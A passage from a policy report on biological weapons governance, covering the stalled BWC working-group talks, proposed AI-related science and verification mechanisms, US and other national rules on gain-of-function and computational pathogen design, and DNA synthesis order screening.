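In 2001 the United States indicated that it could not agree to anything that might come out of the talks, so redrafting the text could not have met its objection. Because the group took decisions by consensus, the negotiations stopped. Several delegations wanted to continue, and Guthrie thinks they could have done so without the consensus rule.

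He is probably right, though it is less clear what they would have achieved. A protocol without the United States would have left the laboratories of one of the treaty's three sponsors outside the system, and other governments might then have asked why they should open theirs. The consensus rule certainly determined how the talks ended, but it is harder to know whether the world would have had a working inspectorate without it.

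Verification then largely disappeared from the formal agenda. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, has said its main achievement was breaking a 21-year deadlock.

### The working group and its two mechanisms

The 2022 conference set up a Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention and gave it seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
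- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII
- organisation, institutions and finance

The conference also proposed two new bodies, which diplomats call mechanisms. One would review science and technology, and the other would promote cooperation and assistance. The second would have a small steering group, an advisory group of all States Parties, and a trust fund. Neither can be set up until the working group recommends how.

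The two mechanisms are politically linked. Some delegations insist on giving them equal prominence, and negotiators have reordered paragraphs so that the two texts mirror each other. A dispute over development money can therefore delay a body that would advise on AI. Guthrie was struck by how seldom anyone in the cooperation talks asked how the new mechanism would attract new money from donors. If it only redirects existing funds, he writes, it will have been a paper exercise.

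The conference had encouraged the BWC Working Group to finish by the end of 2025, the year of the treaty's fiftieth anniversary. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven sessions from March 2023 to December 2025. By August 2026, the group had held an eighth session and spent 50 working days on substance.

### What the scientific body would look like

The idea of a scientific body for the Convention dates back to at least 2016 and has drawn interest from more than one camp. That year, Russia formally proposed a scientific advisory committee and the United States submitted a paper on what makes a science review effective, according to a meeting summary by the InterAcademy Partnership.

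The current draft provides for a Review Group, which would report to States Parties every year, and a smaller Reporting Committee. Each Review Conference would receive a compilation of five years' work. The experts would act in their own capacity, not as government representatives. Temporary working groups could study particular subjects, and AI would be an obvious candidate. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommends an independent subsidiary body with the flexibility to bring in more experts when needed.

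Several disputes over its design would affect how useful it could be on AI. Some delegations want its reports to be adopted by consensus, though many of them would accept a report that sets out the experts' differences. The chair of the working group, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, was among those who recognised that a scientific finding differs from a political decision. Experts disagree considerably about how much AI adds to biological risk. If every sentence needed unanimous support, one dissenter could remove any finding that a government disliked.

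Temporary working groups could also be slow to set up, because some states want only a Review Conference to be able to create them. The last conference came just before ChatGPT's release, so under that rule a group on large language models could not have started before 2027. The draft includes a faster route, in which the chair of the mechanism proposes a group in writing and it goes ahead unless a government objects. Each government would still have a veto, and the draft leaves open who would pay for the group.

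Negotiators have also argued over whether the mechanism should continue until a Review Conference decides to end it, or lapse unless each conference renews it. Under a consensus rule, a single state could keep the mechanism going under the first option by blocking a decision to end it, or end it under the second by blocking renewal. The draft that Meyer read out in August 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, would have the Review Conference decide on "the renewal of its mandate".

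Some smaller points are also unsettled. Delegates asked what should happen to an expert who fails to declare a conflict of interest, since the draft contains no penalty. Guthrie, who has sat on such committees, thinks the damage to the expert's reputation is penalty enough. The question is relevant to AI because companies employ many of the people who know the most advanced models best. In August, the delegations nearly settled the wording on geographical and gender balance, but the United States was the only one that did not join them.

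### The Trieste exercise

The Trieste meeting was an attempt to learn how such a body might work before governments had agreed to create one. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, ran it with the US National Academies on 27 and 28 February 2024. The organisers tested the "hybrid" model then under discussion in Geneva, in which a large open meeting gathers information and a smaller group of experts examines it further.

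They held the open stage online in November 2023 to narrow the questions. The experts who then came to Trieste represented all five of the UN's regional groups, and another 20 people were invited to observe online. The vice-chairs came from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, the United States and Switzerland. One of the rapporteurs worked at the Pasteur Institute of Iran. Jonathan Forman, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, played the part of the body's science adviser.

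After three briefings, the participants split into two groups. Each group considered how AI could help or harm biotechnology and international cooperation, and then security. They focused particularly on protein design, which they saw as immediately relevant to the Convention because the same ability that produces a drug might also produce a toxin or an infectious protein. They thought a temporary working group of members from virology, microbiology, biochemistry and AI should examine it.

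Their assessment of the danger was fairly cautious. They wrote that nobody had yet reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI, and that the protein-design tools of early 2024 did not scale up to anything as complex as a virus. The second observation soon became outdated. When Meyer opened the August 2026 session, he cited recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The participants had expected some technical limits to ease, and wanted AI to be a standing item on any future body's agenda. They also suggested a primer on AI for diplomats, and warned that worry about AI could draw attention away from older biological threats that may be easier to carry out.

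The participants informally endorsed the report, and the exercise did not aim to make recommendations. The organisers judged it a successful proof of concept. It shows that scientists from 32 countries, including some whose governments are at odds, can produce a sensible common account of AI in two days. It is much weaker evidence that a real advisory body could do the same, because the organisers chose the participants, the participants knew that nobody would attribute their remarks to them, and no government had to accept the result.

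### How one state can block a result

In the working group, consensus means in practice that no delegation objects, so one state can block a proposal on its own. The rule also applies to the package as a whole. Delegates accept individual paragraphs *ad referendum* (provisionally) and need not stand by any of them if the full report fails. UN talks on autonomous weapons work the same way, so any single country can thwart an agreement there, according to the Associated Press story *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (WFTV, 2026).

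The seventh session, in December 2025, was the last chance to meet the anniversary deadline. Delegates went through the draft report paragraph by paragraph. On the second day they worked until nine in the evening, when tiredness and computer trouble stopped them, according to CBW Events' *Slow reading* (2025). When the session closed, they had just reached page 21 of 29 and had agreed on about half of the text. Guthrie criticises Iran in particular, which he says repeatedly proposed amendments reflecting positions that no other delegation had supported in earlier sessions.

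The annual Meeting of States Parties began the following Monday and ended the same day. For the third year running, Russia objected to the arrangements for observers. This prevented the meeting from adopting its rules of procedure, which it needed before it could discuss anything of substance. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that a 20-minute pause for consultations stretched to 90 minutes without producing agreement. About a dozen delegations spoke afterwards, and none of them explicitly supported Russia.

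Meyer suggested using the room, already paid for, to continue the working group's talks informally. Belgium replied that its experts had gone home. Meyer then proposed that the experts follow by webcast, but Russia blocked that too because the consultations were informal. Because of these disputes, States Parties have not properly discussed the support unit's annual report or the management of their budget since 2022.

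A reasonable argument for consensus is that governments are more likely to carry out agreements they have accepted. A verification scheme adopted over Russian or American objections, for example, would not get inspectors into Russian or American laboratories. Delegations rarely get everything they want, but each can agree as long as it sees more to gain than to lose. However, the rule depends on every state wanting some agreement, and a government that is content with the Convention as it stands gives up nothing by refusing.

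Some delegations would like the annual meeting to be able to act when a Review Conference deadlocks. It did so in 2017, when it adopted a programme of work for 2018 to 2020 after the 2016 conference failed to agree on one and passed the task to it. But the annual meeting would first have to overcome the obstacles in its own rules of procedure.

### The August 2026 session and the dispute over transfers

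The eighth session, in February 2026, made modest progress, according to CBW Events (2026). At the ninth, from 17 to 21 August, the draft showed text that delegates had agreed in a formal meeting in green and text they had agreed only in informal talks in yellow. Meyer planned to begin by getting formal agreement on the yellow text. Instead, delegations began to reject wording in the formal meeting that they had already accepted informally. He ended the first day early and told them to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

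The talks moved faster once Meyer shifted most of the work into small, closed groups, although some countries had only one diplomat available and could not follow them all. Delegates settled the whole section on confidence-building measures and nearly all the sub-paragraphs on what future talks on verification might cover. They also agreed on the scientific body's reporting schedule and on three paragraphs about its Reporting Committee. Iran and the United States both asked for more time on the same proposal.

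Guthrie thought trade restrictions were probably the hardest subject. Many importing countries want to be able to challenge a government that refuses an export licence for biological equipment or technology, and they can cite Article X on peaceful exchange. Exporting countries want to keep the sovereign right to decide whether a sale might contribute to a weapon, and they can cite Article III on transfers. The argument has gone on for decades and takes up considerable time at every Review Conference. A related dispute concerns "unilateral coercive measures", essentially economic and trade sanctions.

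India and Norway led the small group on this subject. By the last day, delegates had rewritten a paragraph on restrictions and limitations on transfers to recall what earlier Review Conferences had said. They accepted it and one of its two sub-paragraphs, leaving the other open. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) still described transfer controls as deeply contested after the session. The outcome could matter for AI because transfers of controlled software and technology in particular have been growing, according to Smith and colleagues. Any language that made it easier to challenge a refused licence might later apply to refusals to transfer biological AI models.

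Delegations also disagreed over who could fund the cooperation mechanism. The United States objected to wording that would let the trust fund accept contributions from donors that are not States Parties, such as the European Union. Every other delegation that spoke favoured a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not.

On 27 August the support unit circulated the seventh revision of the draft, in which, by its calculation, 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow. That figure overstates how close the report is to completion, because all of the agreed text is provisional and the rest includes some of the hardest questions. During the week Meyer had set aside the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting.

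The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, so the 2027 Review Conference may receive a full report, a partial one or none. Meyer has warned that the group may need to find ways for that conference to put its decisions into effect immediately. Otherwise some decisions could have to wait for the next conference, in 2032. On his last working day in Geneva, Bencini told delegates he remained optimistic but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for four more years of talks after a failure, and he has heard individual delegates wonder about using another forum.

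### The American proposal for AI verification

While these talks were under way, US President Donald Trump proposed a different approach to verification in September 2025: an AI-based system for checking compliance with the Convention. SIPRI reports that American diplomats then encouraged other countries at the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, to join the initiative.

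On 15 December 2025, the day the annual meeting collapsed, the United States held a side event in Geneva to discuss the idea. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, attended. Guthrie saw his attendance as a sign of high-level political attention, but noted that much of the proposal was still unresolved. At the August 2026 session, the United States and Germany organised a panel on AI tools for implementing the Convention, a much more modest aim than verification. According to its description, the panel would cover practical near-term uses, and longer-term opportunities once models are more mature and useful data is more available. The initiative seems so far to have produced meetings and some interest, but no working system.

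Delegations in the working group broadly agree that the 2027 conference should create an open-ended group, which any State Party can join, to discuss compliance and verification, but the American position complicates the talks. In February 2026 the United States proposed that the new group concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban having biological weapons and require the destruction of any that exist. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include Article X, and others pointed out that further articles also contain prohibitions. In August the United States also raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the paragraphs on verification.

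The value of an AI system for verification could depend on whether states must supply the data it analyses. If governments have no duty to declare their facilities or hand over records, the system would mostly examine the states with the least to hide. Since 2022, several delegations have argued that no effective verification system is voluntary. Others reply that binding rules could form the core of a system, with voluntary measures around it.

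### What AI could check

Smith and colleagues say that proposals to use AI to detect weapons programmes or verify the treaty are largely untested, and that some are politically contentious. They focus mostly on more ordinary tasks, in which AI would help governments, companies and laboratories follow existing rules.

The most developed of these is monitoring laboratories. Many laboratories already keep time-stamped electronic records of their stocks, chemicals, sequencing runs and equipment, and of who enters which room. A machine-learning model trained on these records can flag departures from a laboratory's normal activity, such as an unusual number of sample withdrawals or chemicals that do not fit an approved protocol. A human inspector then decides whether the departure is significant. Drug manufacturers already use similar methods to spot faults, and during the COVID-19 pandemic some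 regulators relied more heavily on records when they could not travel. There is less evidence for biological laboratories, and much of it comes from software companies' announcements, which the study treats as a guide to where products are heading, not as proof that laboratories use them.

Trade data is another possibility. Some screening tools already use AI to compare the parties to a sale with sanctions lists, known aliases and company registries. Deciding whether an item needs an export licence has proved harder. When users give a publicly available language model the control lists and a product description, it often classifies the product wrongly, because the lists contain several layers of conditions and exceptions. It may classify a harmless product as needing a licence, or miss one that does need it. The study finds these limitations especially significant for technology and software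 still in development, which would include a new biological AI model.

Some companies avoid the problem with tools in which researchers answer a series of questions and difficult cases go to a specialist. A few governments are also trying AI. South Korea has a system that helps classify large quantities of nuclear items, and Australia offers exporters a chatbot on its defence export laws but warns that the answers may be wrong.

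No one has yet used AI to support reporting under the Convention or Resolution 1540, according to the study. AI could, for example, flag inconsistencies within a country's own reports. The Trieste participants suggested that AI could also help to review and summarise governments' confidence-building measures if governments put them in a common digital space. Smith and colleagues also discuss distributed ledgers, which are shared records that show whether anyone has altered an entry. These could help a ministry to prove when it created or changed a document, though they cannot prove that the document was true.

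These tools would probably work best on people who are trying to comply. They could help an honest government find a careless laboratory, which is part of what Article IV requires. But a government with a secret weapons programme controls its own records and can keep the relevant ones out of the system. The Trieste participants accepted that AI might spot patterns of illicit purchases or worrying publications, but they doubted that it could determine intent, and they were concerned about privacy and human rights. They also noted that AI might help to mask illicit work. A team that designed pathogens on an offline computer and had not yet ordered any DNA would create almost nothing for these systems to examine.

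## National rules on biological research and their treatment of computer-only work

The Convention leaves enforcement to its members, so a team that designs pathogens on a computer is mainly a matter for national law. The United States has three sets of rules that might apply to such a team. Whether the criminal ban on biological weapons applies depends on the team's purpose. The select-agent rules apply if the team holds a listed pathogen or toxin, whoever funds the work. Whether research policy applies depends on federal funding. According to the Congressional Research Service, the select-agent programme is the only part of American biosafety and biosecurity oversight with enforceable legal penalties.

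### Criminal law and select agents

Congress put the Convention's ban into criminal law with the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989. Anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires or keeps a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, or attempts or conspires to do so, can go to prison for life. In 2001 Congress added a lesser offence, possessing an agent that no peaceful purpose could justify, which carries up to ten years. Prosecutors can prove this offence without showing that anyone planned an attack.

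Both offences concern physical things. The criminal code's definition of a biological agent, which the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) repeats, covers microorganisms, infectious material and any "naturally occurring, bioengineered, or synthesized component" of them that can cause harm. A sequence in a computer file is none of these. Someone who designs a virus because they want a weapon could still be guilty of an attempt, if a court accepts that the design was a substantial step towards making one, or of conspiracy, if they agreed the plan with somebody else. Designing the same virus out of curiosity is neither crime, and until someone buys materials, evidence of intent would probably have to come from messages, notes or a witness.

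The select-agent rules also apply to physical material and not to computer files. They cover the listed agents and some genetic material, including DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. A laboratory that holds such a genome must therefore register even if it does not hold the virus, but it does not have to register to store the genome's sequence on a computer. A virus that an AI model designed from scratch, rather than from a listed virus, might fall outside the rules even after someone made it, until officials added it to the list.

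### The 2024 policy and Executive Order 14292

The third layer has changed the most. In May 2024, the Biden White House merged the separate reviews for dual-use research of concern and for research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Under NIH's *NOT-OD-25-061*, a notice to grantees, researchers had to check their projects against both categories when they applied for funding and throughout the work, and to involve a local review committee if a project seemed to qualify. The policy offered only voluntary guidance for computer-only (*in silico*) work.

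Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach as too weak, gave the new policy an A minus in a *New York Times* article (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He thought it was much clearer and more specific than the older guidance.

Institutions had prepared for the 2024 policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). In it he accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. He suspended federal funding for such research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. He also asked for a strategy to govern, limit and track some research that receives no federal money, according to a summary by the law firm Lathrop GPM, *Trump Executive Order Restricts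 Funding for Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*.

The NIH acted quickly on the suspension. In May, it told grantees in its *Implementation Update* (2025) to review their current projects for potentially dangerous work and find safe ways to halt it, and a notice on terminating or suspending that work followed in June. The 120-day deadline for the replacement policy passed at the start of September 2025. Later that month Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that no policy had appeared and that there were signs the NIH was still funding risky virology. The eventual policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and until then American researchers had a suspension without the detailed rules that were supposed to follow it.

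### What counts as dangerous gain-of-function research

The 2026 policy bans federal funding for research with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society. In slightly simplified form, the outcomes are:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it
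3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or helping it to evade detection
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues the agent can infect
6. making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent
7. creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent

A footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural cells. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the ban, reads the list as covering the H5N1 experiments of 2011 and any reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The seven outcomes closely follow those in the executive order, though the sixth is now broader. NIH's June 2025 notice, *NOT-OD-25-127*, mentioned only human populations in that outcome.

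Research must meet both parts of the definition. Changing the host range of a harmless laboratory virus would achieve the fifth outcome, but the work would not be dangerous gain-of-function research unless it could also do substantial damage to an area such as public health, farming, the economy or national security. The definition lists "an information hazard", meaning harm from spreading knowledge, among the possible consequences, although the policy mostly does not restrict computer work.

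A second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes. Work falls into this category only if experts in the field expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Agencies may fund this work after a review.

The 2014 policy relied on a list of pathogens, but both of these categories can apply to any biological agent. The broader scope matters for AI because a model can generate a design for a virus that nobody has named yet.

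### Review, penalties and timetable

A scientist who applies for federal money must first decide whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous, and attest to the answer in writing. If the project may be either, the scientist and a local review committee, with at least five members who know the life sciences, write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. If the funding agency is seriously considering the project, the scientist and committee then prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.

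A single national review body then examines the project and makes a recommendation to the agency, within 90 days if practicable. For public health or agricultural emergencies and matters critical to national security, officials can ask for a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days. The plan must ensure that the experiment never becomes dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project meets that definition, better containment does not make it acceptable.

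After the award, the local committee checks the project at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists said their work was outside the definitions.

A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life-sciences money for up to five years. Agencies may hold an institution responsible for a violation by one of its researchers. They must also state in each award that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. Lawyers writing for Mondaq (2026) point out that a false certification could therefore expose an institution to a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained by deception.

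The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the national review body, and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance and publish lists of foreign "entities of concern". Institutions have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to set up their committees. However, the policy's opening pages give agencies 180 days, not 120, to issue guidance.

Little of this seems to have happened on time. Under NIH's notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), every project the agency had already flagged stays on hold until it writes its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* (2026), a running list of regulatory changes, includes NIH notices up to 16 November, the day before the guidance was due. It still has the policy on its watchlist and advises readers to keep looking out for guidance. Some of the projects have now been on hold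 for about eighteen months.

The NIH has drafted a separate biosafety policy to replace the guidelines it first issued in 1976. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a plan to extend coverage from recombinant and synthetic DNA to all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk work. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), the new rules would cover unmodified disease-causing agents, toxins and prions (infectious proteins). They would still apply only to institutions with NIH support, and only to research "in laboratory settings", so they would not bring computer-only projects under review. The comment period closed on 19 October.

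### The rule on computation

The 2026 policy does not ban purely computational research, even when scientists use models to design new kinds of agent, "unless it involves an entity of concern". An entity of concern is a listed country, or a listed institution or individual working outside the United States.

The policy applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that would meet either definition, even if the idea came from a computer. The plan triggers the review, before any laboratory work begins. A scientist who asks for a grant to design such a virus and then grow it needs a review before starting either stage, while one who asks only for the design money can go ahead without a review, at least until a later proposal includes growing the virus.

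The exception depends on who the research partner is, and has little to do with how dangerous a computation is. Agencies may not fund *any* life-sciences research with an entity of concern, and the clause keeps that ban in force for computer work. An American team could lose its funding if it built a harmless protein model with a partner in a listed country, while a team with no such partner could use federal money to design a more transmissible virus. The clause makes sense as a measure against foreign rivals, but it is poorly suited to preventing dangerous designs.

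The policy's wording also suggests that institutions should not ignore computational work altogether. Its definition of life-sciences research includes bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must evaluate all their life-sciences research against the policy's definitions, and their scientists must consider "informational" risks as well as biological ones. On a plain reading, a university has to look at a computational project but has no duty to stop it or send it for national review. Guidance from the agencies could settle how closely the university must look.

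In the White House's policy on high-risk life sciences, the science office promises to convene an interagency group to monitor developments involving both biology and AI. The policy gives the group no power to approve, refuse or inspect anything, and sets no date for a first meeting. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* goes further than the policy when it describes the group as a new oversight body that will review the technology's use.

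### The same project in three places

Suppose someone uses a biological AI model to design a version of an animal virus that could infect a new host species, the fifth outcome on the list. They have a peaceful purpose and no foreign partner. They might do this at a university with federal life-sciences grants, at a company with only private funding, or at home.

| Setting | Design on a computer | Laboratory work |
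|---|---|---|
| University with federal grants | No ban. The university evaluates the project against the 2026 definitions | No federal money if the work is dangerous; national review if it is potentially dangerous; NIH biosafety rules; select-agent rules if the virus is listed |
| Company with private money only | No research rule | Select-agent rules if the virus is listed. The government encourages equivalent oversight but does not require it |
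| Home | No research rule | Select-agent rules if the virus is listed |

Criminal law applies in all three places, but only to someone who has a hostile purpose or a biological agent that no peaceful purpose could justify. The differences in the first column of rules are small because nobody needs permission to produce the design. The differences become large once laboratory work begins or, at the university, once a grant proposal mentions such work.

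Even at the university, which rules apply depends on who funds the work. If a private donor pays for the laboratory stage, the university must identify the work and report it to its main federal funder every year, but the federal funding ban does not apply to the donor's money. The NIH's biosafety rules still apply because they cover the whole institution.

A company without federal funding has fewer duties than a federally funded institution. The U.S. Government policy "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to set up similar reviews, and failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for grants or contracts. A firm that hopes for government business might take this seriously, but for one with patient investors and no interest in federal money, it is close to a request. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would need further legislation,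 and a working group will explore what to do about private funding.

That encouragement is addressed to companies, universities and other legal entities, so it does not even cover the person at home. In practice, this person would have trouble getting past the design because they would lack equipment, skill and perhaps a supplier willing to sell them the DNA. These obstacles are separate from research oversight, and the last one depends on how suppliers screen orders.

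The project could also go unreviewed if it were split between two organizations, even if neither intended to evade the policy. A federally funded university team could design the virus, with no plan to make it, and publish the sequence. A private company could then make the virus from the published paper. The university would have complied with the policy because it proposed no laboratory work, and the company would not have needed a review because it took no federal money.

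### Canada, the United Kingdom and China

Other governments have tied their rules less closely to public funding. Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act generally requires a licence for anyone who handles a human pathogen above the lowest risk group, whether they work for a university, a company or themselves. The Act lists pathogens but also covers unlisted ones that belong to the higher risk groups. Applicants who intend to do research must explain how the organisation will manage its biosafety and biosecurity risks, in practice including the risks of dual-use research.

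The Canadian system closes the funding gap, because it would treat the university, the company and the home alike once somebody had made the virus. It would probably also cover a dangerous virus that was too new to be on any list. It leaves most of the computational gap open, because the licence is for activities with pathogens and toxins and so would do little about the design stage.

British rules are spread across several laws and funders' policies. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it a crime to develop or keep biological agents without a peaceful justification. Sites that hold pathogens listed in the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 must notify the government and accept police advice on security. Separate regulations require anyone who genetically modifies microorganisms in a contained laboratory to assess the risks, and to notify regulators or obtain their consent for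 riskier work. These duties apply with or without a grant, but dual-use review comes largely from the major research funders, which ask applicants and their institutions to consider misuse, so a private company may not face such a review.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, takes a broader approach, sorting biotechnology research and development into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must obtain approval or file a record with the authorities. Individuals may not buy or hold certain controlled equipment and biological materials. A private person therefore could not lawfully do the laboratory stage of a high-risk project at home. The law defines biotechnology research broadly, to include efforts to understand and modify organisms. Officials could perhaps apply it to computational design,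 though much depends on how they classify particular projects.

The 2021 Global Health Security Index, which compares 195 countries' readiness for biological threats, found that more than nine out of ten had no national oversight of dual-use research. Rules on AI do not fill this gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* found that only 27 per cent of 141 countries in the Global South had national AI strategies, and that none of those strategies dealt with biosecurity. A researcher who dislikes one country's rules could fairly easily find another country with none, especially for work that needs only a computer.

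### Is the American policy too vague?

Scientists mainly object to the laboratory rules. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but considers the boundary between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous, the definitions broad and the penalties high. It expects the ban to stop work that the country needs against outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training before it prohibits research on detecting and treating disease. But he thought the policy was a step towards making other countries meet American standards.

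Some of the critics want tighter rules themselves. Lipsitch, who had given the 2024 policy an A minus, said the new one could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how it is implemented, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thought officials intended to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research.

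Officials deny this. In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's preparedness agency, ASPR, says that the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research or its publication, and that it does not ban essential medical products. The agency describes the policy as a single clear standard replacing several complex and subjective ones. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) calls the policy the first explicit federal prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

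These replies do not really answer the complaint. A scientist deciding what to attest needs to know where "substantial risk" begins, but the policy defines only the lower threshold, non-trivial likelihood. Which threshold a project meets determines whether it goes to review or cannot get federal money. With five years of ineligibility at stake, a cautious university lawyer will probably advise against borderline work, whatever officials intended. But the critics are mostly making predictions, and good guidance with worked examples could remove much of the problem.

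Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes case-by-case oversight of the grey areas because no set of lists could cover everything that biologists might do. This is a persuasive reason to accept some vagueness in rules that apply to AI, although a definition based on outcomes can cover a new organism only if somebody predicts what it will do.

### Whether to regulate the computer work

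A design can do harm even if its author never enters a laboratory. Once a team has published a dangerous sequence, nobody can reliably withdraw it, and the people who later make the virus may be in a country with no rules. A review triggered only by a plan to make the agent would then come too late. This is the best reason to regulate some computational research, and it fits the policy's concern with information hazards. Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey proposed in *Nature* that dual-use policies should reflect the risks of AI while acknowledging the benefits of modifying viruses, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The Trump administration itself warned in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that AI could open new routes to harmful pathogens, according to Nextgov.

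The Congressional Research Service, however, cautions that AI-generated designs may not be viable and may pose no risk. If most of them fail, a reviewer would spend a lot of time on viruses that could never exist, with no experimental results to separate them from the few that might. Physical steps, such as ordering DNA and working in a laboratory, are also easier to observe, and a government that concentrates on them can leave thousands of harmless computational projects alone.

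The harm to medicine could be considerable, because updating a vaccine can mean predicting how a virus would escape it, which is close to the second outcome on the list. A broad licensing rule for such predictions would burden vaccine designers every day in the hope of occasionally catching someone dangerous. It would also be very hard to enforce against a person with a laptop. Those most likely to obey it would be university researchers, whose work is already monitored by colleagues, funders and committees.

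Much of the disagreement is about whether "regulation" means requiring permission to run a calculation or checking what happens to the result. Requiring permission for every calculation seems to impose too much burden for the benefit. A narrower rule might ask a federally funded team to consult its existing review committee before it publishes a complete design that would meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research if anyone made it. The committee would have fewer cases than if it reviewed every calculation, and the team could continue its computational work in the meantime. The rule would not cover private companies or people working at home, and a reviewer might easily misjudge an untested design. But it would address projects that use public money to design a dangerous virus and private money to make it.

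The 2026 policy already asks researchers to plan how they will share information from potentially dangerous laboratory projects, and suggests that journals consider extra review for manuscripts about them. Extending those precautions to complete designs would be a modest change in procedure. Officials could consider it when they write the overdue guidance, and again when they review the policy, which they must do at least every four years.

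## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

A virus or protein designed with a biological AI model starts out as a string of letters in a file. Testing the design usually requires turning it into physical DNA or RNA, which many laboratories order from specialised suppliers. The supplier can therefore examine the design and ask who wants it before making the DNA or RNA. Researchers can now assemble the sequences they buy into genes or even whole genomes of bacteria and viruses, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting by the journal *Science*.

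Screening DNA orders is attractive for AI policy because it doesn't depend on controlling any model. A supplier can examine a sequence whether the customer copied it from a paper or generated it with an open-weight model, which can't be recalled once released. Someone can design a virus at home without anyone's permission, but would probably still have to buy the DNA. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that screening also puts very little burden on AI developers, because the suppliers do most of the work.

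### How a supplier checks an order

The supplier's software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks that the customer is genuine. If the software finds a sequence of concern, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes this process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier can fill the order, delay it to ask questions, or refuse it. It may also report a worrying order to the authorities, and it keeps records so investigators can later trace who bought what.

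A match alone is not a reason to refuse an order. Laboratories that develop vaccines and diagnostic tests often need genes from dangerous viruses, so the software will flag their ordinary work. The customer check distinguishes a hospital laboratory from a stranger with no plausible use for the same gene. It takes far more staff time than the sequence check, and less of it can be automated.

### From voluntary practice to the 2024 framework

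Suppliers began screening orders long before any government required it. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private developers wrote screening software for them in the mid-2000s. In 2009 leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed on a common protocol for checking sequences and customers, keeping records and alerting the authorities. The US health department followed with voluntary guidance. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes the government as one step behind the industry.

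*Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that governments should support voluntary industry guidelines for screening rather than regulate, because regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when the technology moves quickly. But a supplier that skips screening saves money and may win the order. Gammack calls the consortium's arrangement useful but largely an honour system, in which one company's failure can undo everyone else's work.

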